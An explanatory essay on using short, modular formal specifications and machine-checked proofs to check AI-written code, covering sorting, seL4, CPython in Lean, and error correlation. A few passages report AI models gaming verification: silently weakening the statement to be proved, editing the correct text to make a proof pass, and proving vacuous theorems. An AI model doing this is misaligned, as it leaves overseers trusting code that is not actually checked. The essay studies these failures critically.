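# Short, modular formal specifications for checking AI-generated code

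## Programs, specifications and machine-checked proofs

A formal specification is a statement, in a language with an exact meaning, of what a program may and may not do. The implementation is the program that should meet the specification. Formal verification means proving that the implementation meets the specification for every possible input, with a proof that a machine can check. Researchers have built tools for such proofs since the 1960s, but the proofs took so much expert labour that few projects outside research attempted them. AI models now write both programs and proofs quickly. People still have to get the specification right, either by writing it themselves or by reading what a model wrote and judging whether it matches what they want.

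Specialists disagree about what counts as a specification. *Specification Engineering* (Chechik, Kang and colleagues), the record of a September 2025 seminar, defines formal specifications as mathematically precise descriptions of a system's behaviour or properties. It also reports that some participants counted nearly everything a software project produces as a specification, including code, and that one working group included the history of a developer's prompts to a chatbot. For proofs, the narrow sense is more useful, in which a specification is a statement that a program can violate.

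### Sorting a list

Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook, contains a sorting program made of two small functions. The function `insert` puts one number into its place in a list, just before the first number that is at least as large. The function `sort` takes the first number off a list, sorts the rest, and then uses `insert` to put the first number back where it belongs. The specification fits on one line:

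    for every list L:  in_order(sort(L))  and  rearrangement(L, sort(L))

The terms "in order" and "rearrangement" also need definitions. An empty list or a list with one item is in order. A longer list is in order if its first item is no larger than its second and the rest of the list, starting from the second item, is in order. One list is a rearrangement of another if it has the same items, each the same number of times.

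The specification needs both halves of the line. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when someone writes only the first half, which requires the output to be in order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order, and a verifier will confirm it. If the specification requires only that the output be a rearrangement of the input, a program can meet it by returning its input unchanged.

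The specification of a single function usually has a precondition, which must hold when the function starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it finishes. For `insert`, the precondition is that the list is already in order. Filliâtre's *Insertion sort (lists)* writes this function for the verification tool Why3, with one `requires` line for the precondition and two `ensures` lines for the postconditions that the result is in order and that it is a rearrangement of the old list plus the new number. If the precondition is broken, the postconditions are not guaranteed. For example, inserting 2 into the list 3, 1 gives 2, 3, 1, which is out of order because of an error in the code that supplied the list.

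Software Foundations tests `sort` by running it on the first eleven digits of pi and comparing the result with the expected list. This shows that `sort` works on that list, but there are infinitely many others, so no number of tests can cover them all.

A proof covers every list at once. The empty list is already in order, and `sort` returns it unchanged. For a longer list, suppose that `sort` already works on everything after the first number. The program sorts that remainder, so the precondition of `insert` holds. `insert` therefore returns a list that is in order and contains the first number plus the remainder and nothing else. Every list can be built from the empty one by adding numbers at the front, so `sort` works on every list. This kind of argument is called induction. A machine-checked version spells out every step, including those a human reader would accept without checking.

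The difference matters in practice. TimSort is the default sorting method in Java, Android and Python, and de Gouw and de Boer, two researchers in the Netherlands, estimate that it runs on billions of devices. They tried to prove it correct with KeY, a verifier for Java, but failed because some inputs made it crash. According to ERCIM News' *java bug fixed with formal methods*, people had known about the bug since 2013, but nobody had fixed it correctly. *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken* (2015) gives the conditions for the crash and a repaired version. It also gives a KeY proof that this crash cannot happen in the repaired version, which is a smaller claim than the one-line specification above.

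Code from AI models has the same weakness. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real issues from Python projects, checking its fixes against both formal specifications and tests that the model could not see. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test were still wrong on some input.

Reasoning about programs that change data as they run also requires invariants. An invariant is a condition that holds in every state a program can reach, such as that stock in a warehouse system never falls below zero. A loop invariant need only hold each time the program reaches the start of a loop. Finding one can be awkward. Filliâtre's *Insertion sort (arrays)* sorts an array in place by shifting items to the right to make room. Halfway through, the array 1, 3, 2 has become 1, 3, 3. The 2 now exists only in a temporary variable, so the array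 is not a rearrangement of the original at that point. The condition that holds is that the array would be a rearrangement if the program put the saved number back at the current position. Programmers get such conditions wrong even when the code is right. In *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, Schmitt and Ulbrich proved another of Java's standard sorting programs correct but found that a loop invariant written in its source code did not hold.

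A concrete description refines a more abstract one when the abstract one allows everything the concrete one can do. For example, a specification for sorting letters by date allows two letters with the same date to appear in either order. A program that keeps their original order refines this specification, and so does a program that swaps them. Refinement can also apply to much larger systems. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes a project to verify the software that runs language models. Mathematically, a model's next word fragment is a function of its weights and the preceding text. The software that computes it uses many tricks to save time and memory, and the project aims to prove that the software still refines the function.

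### From tests to complete specifications

A specification can be partial. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a range of four kinds of specification. At one end are tests, which pair an input with its expected output. Next are code contracts, which are conditions that the program checks as it runs, such as that each item in the output is no larger than the next. They apply to every run, but they slow the program down and catch an error only after it has happened. Logical contracts, the third kind, can make claims about all inputs, such as "for every list". No single run can confirm such a claim, so a verifier has to prove it before the program runs.

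Small languages for one kind of task are at the far end of this range, with specifications complete enough for a tool to generate the code. Lahiri's example is 3D, a language for describing data formats. AI agents translated internet standards from English into 3D, and a compiler produced provably correct parsers (programs that read incoming data) for 20 network formats.

Six tools come up often in this work, and three of them are proof assistants. People or AI models write definitions, theorems and proofs in a proof assistant, and it checks the proofs.

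- Lean is a proof assistant and a programming language in one, and the one that has caught on most among mathematicians.
- Rocq, formerly Coq, dates from 1984; its best-known product is CompCert, a compiler for the C language with a proof of correctness.
- Isabelle dates from 1986, and researchers used it to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.
- Dafny is a programming language with preconditions and postconditions built in, and an automatic solver for logical formulas does much of the proving.
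- Verus does a similar job for programs in Rust, a language for systems software; Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025), in *VeruSAGE*, took 849 proof tasks from eight systems that developers had verified with it.
- TLA+ describes a design as a set of states and the steps between them, usually apart from the code, and a companion tool explores the states that the design can reach.

In a proof assistant, someone has to supply the whole argument. Dafny's solver finds much of it automatically, though users often still have to add loop invariants and other hints, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). A drawback of this automation, as Donaldson notes, is that a proof that used to succeed can fail after a change that doesn't affect meaning, such as renaming a variable. Eisele's *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java* (2026) tries both TLA+ and Lean on a stock-keeping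 rule. TLA+ lets one describe a model and explore its states, while Lean lets one prove that an operation preserves the rule for every allowed input. Either way, someone first has to define exactly where the rule applies.

### What the guarantee rests on

A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms, regardless of who or what wrote the proof. The guarantee also depends on things other than the checker. Everything that must be correct but is not itself proved is called the trusted base.

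*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a researcher who works on verified compilers, sets out the smallest trusted base, in which the compiler has its own proof and the user needs to trust only the specification and the proof checker. This slightly understates what the user must trust, since the processor also has to behave as the compiler's proof assumes. Most projects require more trust. Donaldson describes how researchers found bugs in Dafny's compiler by feeding it random programs. Such a bug can leave the proof about the source code valid while the machine runs something else.

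The SWE-Proof benchmark shows how much can remain unproved when the code belongs to an ordinary project. The programs are in Python, but the proofs are about a counterpart of each fix, written in a language that the verifier can handle. Ma and colleagues do not verify the existing functions that a fix calls. They describe each one by an axiom, an assumption about what it does, and test the axiom by running the real function on many inputs. They also compare the verified counterpart with the real code on at least 100,000 generated inputs. These are good checks, but they can miss errors on inputs they don't cover. Ma and colleagues also say that no formal guarantee can establish that a specification matches what somebody meant by a request in English.

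### Why AI changes the question

Kleppmann (December 2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Kleppmann reasons that for most software, proofs have cost more than the expected damage from the bugs they would prevent, and much of that damage falls on users anyway. The seL4 proof took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, and Kleppmann's self-described wild guess is that a few hundred people in the world can do such work. A model that writes proofs would lower their cost. Its fabrications would do little harm, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. AI also raises the demand for proofs, since Kleppmann would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review it. Eventually, on this view, developers will look at generated code as rarely as they now look at a compiler's machine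 code.

The claim about the effort proofs require has held up well. The compiler researcher's essay reports that in February 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in about four days, while a comparable proof had taken the researcher several months by hand. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), these proofs show that the code will not crash or misuse memory when it starts from one of 239 entry points, on inputs under 64 megabytes, in a modelled computing environment. This guarantee is valuable and goes far beyond what tests could establish, but a library could meet it and still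 compute the wrong answer every time.

A proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the theorem or in the definitions underneath it, so the compiler researcher Donaldson urges special care before letting AI work on specifications and proofs together. Donaldson also warns that models sometimes silently weaken the statement they are supposed to prove, which makes the proof easier and gives the checker no reason to reject it.

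Kleppmann grants that the challenge will move to the specification, but thinks writing one is vastly easier than writing a proof by hand. He also thinks the risk of losing meaning when AI translates between English and formal language is manageable. Donaldson has found specifications harder to write than optimists in the field have claimed. Once models write the proofs, the comparison with proofs matters less than whether people end up with the right specification, and Lahiri is more worried about that than Kleppmann is.

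Lahiri uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what code does and what the person who asked for it had in mind. Suppose a user asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the function could return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, dropping every number that repeats. A human developer would draw on knowledge of the project or ask, whereas a model tends to pick the reading that is most common in its training data. Either reading can be written as a formal specification, and code that implements it can be proved correct, so the proof doesn't help a user who got the wrong one.

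The gap is as old as programming, but Lahiri sees AI widening it, because models produce code faster than anyone can review it and because their code looks right, which makes the remaining errors harder to spot. He proposes having AI turn informal requests into specifications that tools can check. But only the user can say whether such a specification is correct, and Lahiri regards validating specifications as the central bottleneck. When Ma and colleagues gave Claude a correct formal specification along with each issue, the share of issues it resolved rose from 85% to 95%. However, the pipeline that produced those specifications worked from the known fix, which doesn't exist for new software.

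Someone who never reads the generated code must rely on the specification. How long can a specification be before it is as hard to read as the program? Kleppmann's comparison with compilers depends on the answer, because programmers can ignore machine code only as long as the source code is easier to understand. How should a specification be divided, given that fitting two parts together may expose a mistake, or the mistake may go unnoticed in a gap between them? Does a model, a specialist or the person who asked for the software check that the specification matches what people want, and how often do they get it right?

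## Why a specification as long as the program gives little assurance

Suppose an AI model writes a 2,000-line payroll program, a 2,000-line formal specification of payroll, and a proof that the program meets the specification. The company that ordered the software now knows that the two texts agree, but it can rely on the proof to show that employees will get the right pay only if the specification is right. No tool can determine what the company intended, so a person has to check at least one of the two texts.

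A specification as long as the program is probably no easier to review than the program itself. Both contain roughly the same number of decisions, or points where the author could have written something else, such as whether the overtime rate starts with the fortieth hour or the forty-first. A reader who overlooks one wrong decision in ten in the code will overlook about as many in the specification, and may do worse, because far more people can read Python than Isabelle. A blog post on benjamincongdon.me argues that reviewing an AI-written specification is of little use to someone who doesn't know the proof system well enough to spot the flaws. A company that pays for a proof still has to review as much text, and is likely to miss about as many errors.

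Length only roughly indicates how hard a specification is to understand. A specification can leave out decisions about speed and storage, so 2,000 lines of it might be easier to follow than 2,000 lines of code. But one that settles every detail starts to resemble a program.

The argument also leaves out a benefit of the proof, which is that it compares the program and the specification everywhere. If the program pays overtime from the forty-first hour and the specification requires it from the fortieth, the proof fails and someone has to look at that line. A specification of any length can catch errors this way, as long as it doesn't contain the same ones.

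### How shared mistakes survive a proof

Say that each text gets any given decision wrong with probability p. If the errors are independent, both texts are wrong on the same decision with probability p². But authors who work from the same request, or learned from the same material, tend to make some of the same mistakes. The correlation r measures this tendency. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the two texts always go wrong together. The chance that both are wrong is then

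    p² + r · p(1 − p)

The first term accounts for both errors occurring together by chance. The second is the covariance of the two errors, which is their correlation multiplied by p(1 − p), the variance of a single yes-or-no error. The table shows the results for a program with 1,000 decisions and p = 0.01. Without a specification to check it against, such a program would contain about ten wrong decisions.

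| Correlation r | Chance that both texts are wrong on a decision | Decisions where both are wrong | Decisions where only one is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 19.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 1.1 | 17.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 5 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 10 | 0 |

If errors in the specification and the program are independent, a long specification is very valuable. Failed proof attempts show people about twenty places where the two differ, and after they fix these, there is only about a one in ten chance that any wrong decision remains. If the correlation between errors is 0.5, about five of the program's ten errors remain. If it is 1, the proof succeeds on the first attempt and all ten remain.

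The table slightly understates the assurance a proof gives, because the specification and the program can be wrong about the same decision in different ways, and then the proof still fails. But the incorrect text isn't always the one that gets repaired, and in this respect the table overstates the assurance. An AI agent told to make the proof succeed may change the correct text to match the incorrect one.

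Correlation also matters more as authors get better. The second term in the formula is larger than the first when r is greater than p/(1 − p), which is about 0.01 in this example. If better models brought p down to 0.0001, a correlation of 0.01 would make shared errors about a hundred times as common as they would be if errors were independent.

### How often independent authors make the same mistake

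The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the majority output is used. Like a proof that a program matches its specification, this only works well if the writers make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

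Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

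Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave the right results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed on the same input about 127 times, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that they did so 1,255 times. On some inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected that failures would coincide, because some parts of a problem are harder than others and people tend to make mistakes in the same places, such as boundary conditions.

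Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. The programmers in the experiment were students, who may not represent professionals. Later studies with human programmers found much lower error rates, according to Shape of Code, but replications still found shared failures.

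In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI. Coding agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs from the same specification, 23 each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Shape of Code compares the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed with the number that independence would predict:

| Programs | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
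| AI, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The AI programs seem to have failed less often than the students' programs. But in Pascal and Rust, the AI programs' shared failures were about 70 times as common as they would be if programs failed independently, compared with about ten times for the students' programs. This matches the formula, in which correlation accounts for more of the shared errors as total errors fall.

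These ratios don't translate directly into a value of r for a specification and a program, because every program in both experiments came from the same specification, which may have caused some of the shared mistakes. Shape of Code reports no known published study that separates out this cause. The same problem arises in verification, since a model usually derives both the formal specification and the code from one request in English. Writing the two in different languages doesn't make them independent. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which one person wrote three specifications, each in a different specification language, and they call its independence "syntactic only".

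Authors can also share a gap in their knowledge. Zietsman (2026) planted bugs in small Python functions and had AI models review the code without a specification. Claude found textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, every time. The models did worse when the bug broke a professional convention that nobody could infer from the code. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed this in all five runs and labeled the swapped values correct, while Google's Gemini caught it every time. Another function broke a rule for hospital diagnosis codes, and none of the four models tested caught it in any run.

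Each experiment covered only five functions, and today's models may get these particular rules right. The experiments also tested reviewing code rather than writing specifications. Still, a model that is confidently wrong about fuel reserves would probably put the wrong values into both a program and its specification, and the proof would still succeed. A different model might help, as Gemini did, but only if it has learned the rule. A written source helps more reliably. In one of Zietsman's early runs, comments in the code stated the conventions, and the reviewing model was comparing the code with those comments. Zietsman had to remove them to test what the model could find without help.

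Shared errors are hard to rule out by measurement. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Developers of such software therefore can't count on the top row of the first table, even if they find no shared errors in testing.

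A long specification can still help find bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize one of the company's software kits, mostly in Lean, and got 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors from a couple of short prompts. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a company that does verification work, calls this an excellent way to find bugs but adds that it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. Finding some differences between the specification and the program reveals little about the mistakes they share.

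### Long proofs and short properties

A proof can be thousands of times as long as the specification without giving people any more to review, because only the proof checker has to read it.

The October 2026 proofs by Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, are an extreme example, at about 180 million lines of Rocq (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026; OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). For a single program, OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for 18,000 machine instructions.

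All these lines establish a no-crash property that fits in one sentence: on any input below the 64-megabyte limit, the program exits normally and none of its built-in checks fails. The teams didn't have to invent a new specification for each of the 239 entry points, because Google's OSS-Fuzz project already had fuzz tests for them. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library large amounts of random data to see whether it breaks. The teams turned the expected outcome of each test into a property of the compiled program, and Claude wrote the proof. EconoTimes reports that the work took a few weeks.

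Checking even this modest property exposed many errors. According to OpenNET, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the libexpat library that let certain inputs overflow a buffer.

The limits of the guarantee are also easy to state. According to EconoTimes, the proofs assume a single-threaded program with all its libraries in one file and a fixed amount of memory, running on a simplified Linux and a RISC-V processor. They don't cover errors from interacting threads, libraries loaded at startup, or hardware faults.

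A short property still depends on definitions that may be long. For "the program exits normally" to mean anything in Rocq, someone has to define what each machine instruction does and how Linux runs a program. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, considers this trusted part still huge but likes the approach, because proofs about machine code remove the need to trust a compiler or to model each programming language separately. Another advantage over a 2,000-line payroll specification is that all 239 proofs rely on the same definitions. Checking the processor model therefore benefits every proof, including later ones about other software. Keles would like people to name the properties proved about software instead of calling it "formally verified".

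The trusted part of a formal proof can be very long, as Google DeepMind's work on the messaging app Signal shows. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about compiled code from Signal's main library. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted text, which consist of specifications and a model of the processor. There are roughly 250 lines of proof for every trusted line, but the trusted text is still three times as long as the C code of seL4. Even so, the proofs don't guarantee the whole library. They cover a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

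### Copying Python into Lean

*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, November 2026) presents a formal description of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. The description deliberately follows CPython line by line. Python has a reference manual but no precise definition, so in practice its meaning is whatever CPython does. Andrews and Zhang had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite CPython's functions in Lean, along with their error messages and quirks. The result so far is 613,318 lines of Lean, including proofs, and covers about 16% of CPython.

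One of the functions computes how many numbers are in a range. Counting from 0 up to but not including 10 in steps of 3 gives 0, 3, 6 and 9, so the answer is 4. The C function computes this as 1 + (10 − 1 − 0)/3 and has a separate branch for counting down. The Lean copy has the same branches and formula, and also reproduces how C's numbers wrap around when they get too big. Checking whether the formula is right therefore takes as much work with the copy as with the original.

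The agents tested each copy against real Python on at least 50,000 tricky inputs and treated any disagreement as a mistake in the copy. This is sensible when the aim is to describe what CPython does, but it means that a faithful copy contains CPython's bugs. In terms of the formula, Andrews and Zhang were aiming for a correlation of 1. A proof that CPython matches such a copy couldn't reveal anything wrong with CPython.

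Learning more than that required proving theorems about the copies. Andrews and Zhang first asked the agents to copy every function and prove at least one theorem about each. The agents did so, and Lean accepted the proofs. A separate review then rejected more than half of the functions it examined because the theorems, though validly proved, established almost nothing about them. In one file, it accepted just 21%.

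One theorem of this kind was that if the range function returns a number, the number is at least zero. This also holds for a function that always crashes, because it never returns a number. It holds too for a function that returns 0 for very large ranges, and for one that is off by one when counting down. The theorem that the function always returns the right count rules out all three.

From then on, the reviewer asked of every theorem whether a broken version of the function could also satisfy it. Many functions needed several rounds. In the file that implements Python's types, the reviewer accepted none of 142 functions in the first round and 135 by the fifth. The number of accepted functions sometimes fell, because the reviewer withdrew an accepted theorem that turned out to be wrong about real Python, along with everything that relied on it. In the file for enumerations, the number rose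 from 21 to 35 of 39, dropped to 29 and ended at 37. In all, 4,071 functions have passed.

The theorems rely on the copies, which describe CPython's behaviour exactly and in a form Lean can reason about. The theorems gave Andrews and Zhang a standard to check that behaviour against. The stronger theorem about ranges also covers a slower function for very large numbers and the code that chooses between the two functions. It states that they always give the same, correct count. Anyone who knows what a range is can judge that statement without working through the formula.

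The project also produced 418 bug reports about CPython, about 55 of them for bugs that let ordinary code crash Python or corrupt its memory. Andrews and Zhang credit the proofs for these reports. To prove something about a function, the agents had to work out exactly what it does in odd cases, such as when an object changes a dictionary during a lookup for that object. When a statement that should have been true turned out to be false, they had found a possible bug.

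A copy can also be wrong in a way that tests miss. The copy of Python's fast JSON encoder, which turns data into a common text format, left out the possibility that a request for more memory fails. Andrews and Zhang therefore also tested every accepted theorem against real Python, and found several that had valid proofs but were false in practice. This check was especially important because the reviewer was another AI agent, which might miss the same errors as the agent whose work it reviewed.

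A long, exact description can also serve as a standard for new software. In the October project, according to OpenNET, Anthropic generated a new Rust interpreter for part of the Python language and used Verus to prove that it follows a formal account of how CPython behaves. Anthropic also ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both interpreters. The results matched in 99.95% of cases and differed for roughly 850 programs, which OpenNET describes as known edge cases. The proof couldn't replace this comparison because it doesn't show that the formal account matches CPython.

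### Short theorems about a long specification

The most thorough example of short theorems about a long specification is the operating system kernel seL4. Its 8,700 lines of C needed 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 lines of proof for every line of code, according to figures from Kleppmann quoted on benjamincongdon.me. The specification that the C code refines was about 4,900 lines long when the seL4 team finished the first proof in 2009. It describes what each request to the kernel does and omits most details of how. Because the specification is more than half as long as the program, reading it instead of the code would save a reviewer some work, but not a great deal.

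The team later proved two much shorter statements about this specification. Both start from a policy, which lists a system's components and what each may do to the others. The integrity theorem (2011) states that a component can't use the kernel to change anything the policy doesn't allow it to change. The confidentiality theorem (2013) states that a component can't learn anything about another unless the policy allows information to flow between them.

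These theorems make the long specification more trustworthy because their proofs would fail if it contained certain mistakes. Suppose that one of the 4,900 lines let a component write into another's memory. The proof that the C code refines the specification would still succeed if the code had the same mistake, but the integrity proof would fail, even if every reader had missed the line. Someone who has checked the integrity theorem and the definitions it uses can therefore rely on the specification in this respect without having read it all. The theorem and the specification are also unlikely to share a mistake, because the specification describes each request in turn, while the theorem states who may change what.

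Code can also refine its specification and still leak a secret. If the specification lets the kernel choose which of two threads runs next, an implementation could reveal a secret bit by running the first thread when the bit is 0 and the second when it is 1. The team had to remove this kind of freedom from the specification and change how the kernel schedules threads before the confidentiality theorem held.

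A kernel that refused every request would satisfy both theorems, much as a function that always crashes satisfied the weak theorem about ranges. The confidentiality theorem also doesn't cover what a component can infer from how long an operation takes. People still depend on the 4,900 lines to know whether a request to the kernel does what the caller needs.

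## When a specification can be much shorter than the program

The specification of seL4 is more than half as long as its C code, but other specifications are only a small fraction of the length of the program. Database users have written such specifications for decades. Someone who wants the names of all customers in Oslo with an unpaid order can write this in the query language SQL:

    SELECT DISTINCT c.name
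    FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer = c.id
    WHERE c.city = 'Oslo' AND NOT o.paid

The database turns the query into a plan, which is a program for finding the answer. The plan might start with the customers in Oslo and look up each one's orders, or start with the unpaid orders and look up who placed them. It might read a whole table or use an index to find the rows it needs. A plan that works well for a hundred orders may be far too slow for a hundred million, so the database can switch plans as the business grows. The query stays the same, because all these plans find the same names.

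Adam Chlipala, who works on program verification at MIT, uses SQL in *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* to explain how specifications differ from programs. A specification describes the result users want but not how to compute it, and leaves open the choices that don't matter to them. The query above doesn't fix the order of the names, so the database can return them in whatever order is fastest. Programmers keep queries under version control but not the plans, because the database can always make a new plan.

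The line between a specification and a program isn't sharp. When a query runs too slowly, experts inspect the query plan and tell the database to build a particular index, which is an instruction about how to find the answer. Chlipala would rather people state how fast the answer must arrive and leave the method to the database, but SQL queries don't usually include speed requirements.

### What disappears from a file system

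A disk stores data in numbered blocks of a fixed size, and a file system keeps track of which blocks belong to which file. A program that reads a file doesn't need to know any of this. Arkoudas, Zee and colleagues, in *Verifying a file system implementation*, therefore specify a basic Unix-like file system as a table that gives an array of bytes for each file name. Reading and writing a byte take five rules, which look like this in plain words:

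    read(file, i)
      no such file       ->  "file not found"
      i is past the end  ->  "end of file"
      otherwise          ->  byte i of the file

    write(file, i, v)
      no such file       ->  create a file of i + 1 filler bytes, then set byte i to v
      file exists        ->  set byte i to v, adding filler bytes first if i is past the end

The specification can refer simply to "byte i of the file", but the implementation has to find that byte. A root directory maps each file name to the number of an inode, which records the file's size and lists its blocks. Suppose a block holds 100 bytes and a program asks for byte 250. The code looks up the file name to get the inode number, fetches the inode and checks that the file is long enough. It then divides 250 by 100, which gives 2 with a remainder of 50. Counting from zero, it takes entry 2 in the list of blocks, fetches that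 block and returns its byte 50.

Writing involves even more hidden work. The code has separate cases for a write inside the file, a write past the end that still fits in the last block, and a write that needs new blocks, while the specification covers all three with its last rule. The pseudocode for reading and writing totals nearly 60 lines in a dozen procedures. It uses a root directory, an array of inodes, an array of blocks and a counter for each array, where the specification uses a single table.

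The proof also needed 12 invariants that keep the inodes and blocks consistent with each other. Arkoudas and colleagues used 120 lemmas to show that each of ten operations preserves each invariant, and the whole proof is about 5,000 lines long. People who rely on the file system don't have to read the invariants, because they appear only in the proof. They do have to trust the definitions of tables and resizable arrays that the five rules use, but these are general definitions that other specifications can share.

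An invariant can also make the specification itself shorter. In a warehouse system with 50 functions that move goods, a single invariant that stock never falls below zero can replace a postcondition on each function requiring the same thing. Lahiri writes that one well-chosen invariant for a data structure can replace hundreds of conditions on individual functions. The invariant may be what a reviewer most needs to check, though it doesn't describe what each function should do.

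Conditions on individual functions can easily be longer than the code. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification*, a 2012 paper on verifying operating system kernels, gives an example in which 2,500 tokens (words and symbols) of C needed 7,700 tokens of annotations. The paper notes that this matches the three-to-one ratio reported for Microsoft's Hyper-V.

### Optimizations and the size of the gap

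Chlipala suggests that the size gap between a specification and its program often reflects how sophisticated the program's performance optimizations are. If so, the gap should be widest for software where speed matters most. Chlipala offers this as a guiding principle rather than a measured result, but it fits the file system. A faster version could keep recently used blocks in memory without changing the five rules.

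A specification can also be much shorter than the program when the program comes in a simple version and a fast one. *DafnyMPI* (2025) presents a library for verifying programs that run on many processors at once. It includes three numerical examples, one of which computes how heat spreads. Each example has one specification, a sequential implementation and a longer parallel one.

Optimizing a program can also lengthen its proof. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a verified engine that translates programs into machine code as they run. The engine's first version had 4,400 lines of C and about 45 lines of Lean per line of C. The current version has 6,500 lines of C and about 75 lines of Lean per line of C, and the proof grew fastest where the developers added optimizations. The optimizations should not change what the translated programs compute, so they add code and proof without adding requirements.

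Some optimizations affect the specification. In a Hacker News thread on *The Coming Need for Formal Specification* (2025), a programmer who used to write formal specifications said file systems are easy to specify because they can be described as huge arrays of bytes. Another commenter objected that the developers of FSCQ, a verified file system, spent far longer on specifications and proofs than on code. The first programmer replied that FSCQ's specification also covers recovery after a crash, which exposes the file system's internals.

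DFSCQ, a faster successor to FSCQ, shows how this happens. File systems usually write each change to a log first, so that a crash can't leave the change half finished. Writing everything twice is slow, so many file systems skip the log for the contents of files. In *Verifying a high-performance crash-safe file system using a tree specification*, Chen, Chajed and colleagues (2017) found that skipping the log raised the speed of overwriting a large file on Linux's ext4 file system from 152 to 294 megabytes per second.

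Users can't observe the shortcut while the computer is running. But if the computer crashes after a program changes a file and then renames it, the file may have its new name and its old contents. Database developers need to know this can happen, so the specification has to allow for it.

Chen and colleagues first described the shortcut in terms of disk blocks. That specification was short, but anyone using it had to work out which blocks belonged to which file at the time of the crash. The team tried to use it to prove that a short routine for safely replacing a file worked, and gave up. Their second specification uses a sequence of directory trees, one for each change that may not have reached the disk yet. After a crash, the file system matches one of these trees. Deleting a file adds a tree without that file, which takes only a few lines to specify. A write that skips the log changes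 the file in every tree that contains it. This specification doesn't mention blocks or the log, but it would be simpler if the file system didn't take the shortcut. Chlipala's principle therefore works best for optimizations that users can't observe, even after a crash.

The difference in length also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to help verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel with 6,657 lines of code. Their main theorem describes only what appears on the console. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. Scheduling, memory management and disk layout don't appear in the theorem.

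But it covers only a handful of commands, and it no longer restricts what the console shows if the user overwrites the program that reads commands. It also relies on a detailed model of the processor, the memory and the attached devices. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the existing processor model they used, so the model needs checking too.

### Does a precise specification turn into code?

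The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez doubts that specifications are simpler than code. In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), on the blog Haskell for all, Gonzalez argues that a document precise enough to reliably generate a working program has to become code or something very much like it, so writing one doesn't reduce the work. Gonzalez quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who thought that instructing machines in everyday language would not make people's lives easier, and that mathematics had stagnated when it relied on words instead of symbols.

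Gonzalez's main example is Symphony, OpenAI's software for assigning tasks to coding agents. In *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026), OpenAI's engineers describe deciding to have the company's agent Codex write every line of a project. OpenAI released Symphony with a specification, SPEC.md, and invited people to have an agent build the software from it in any language.

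Much of this document reads like a program. One part lists the fields of a database record and their types. Another gives a formula for how long to wait before retrying a failed task: 10 seconds the first time, then twice as long after each failure, up to five minutes. A third repeats the configuration settings, with a note that this is to help coding agents. Gonzalez considers the section of algorithms to be outright code.

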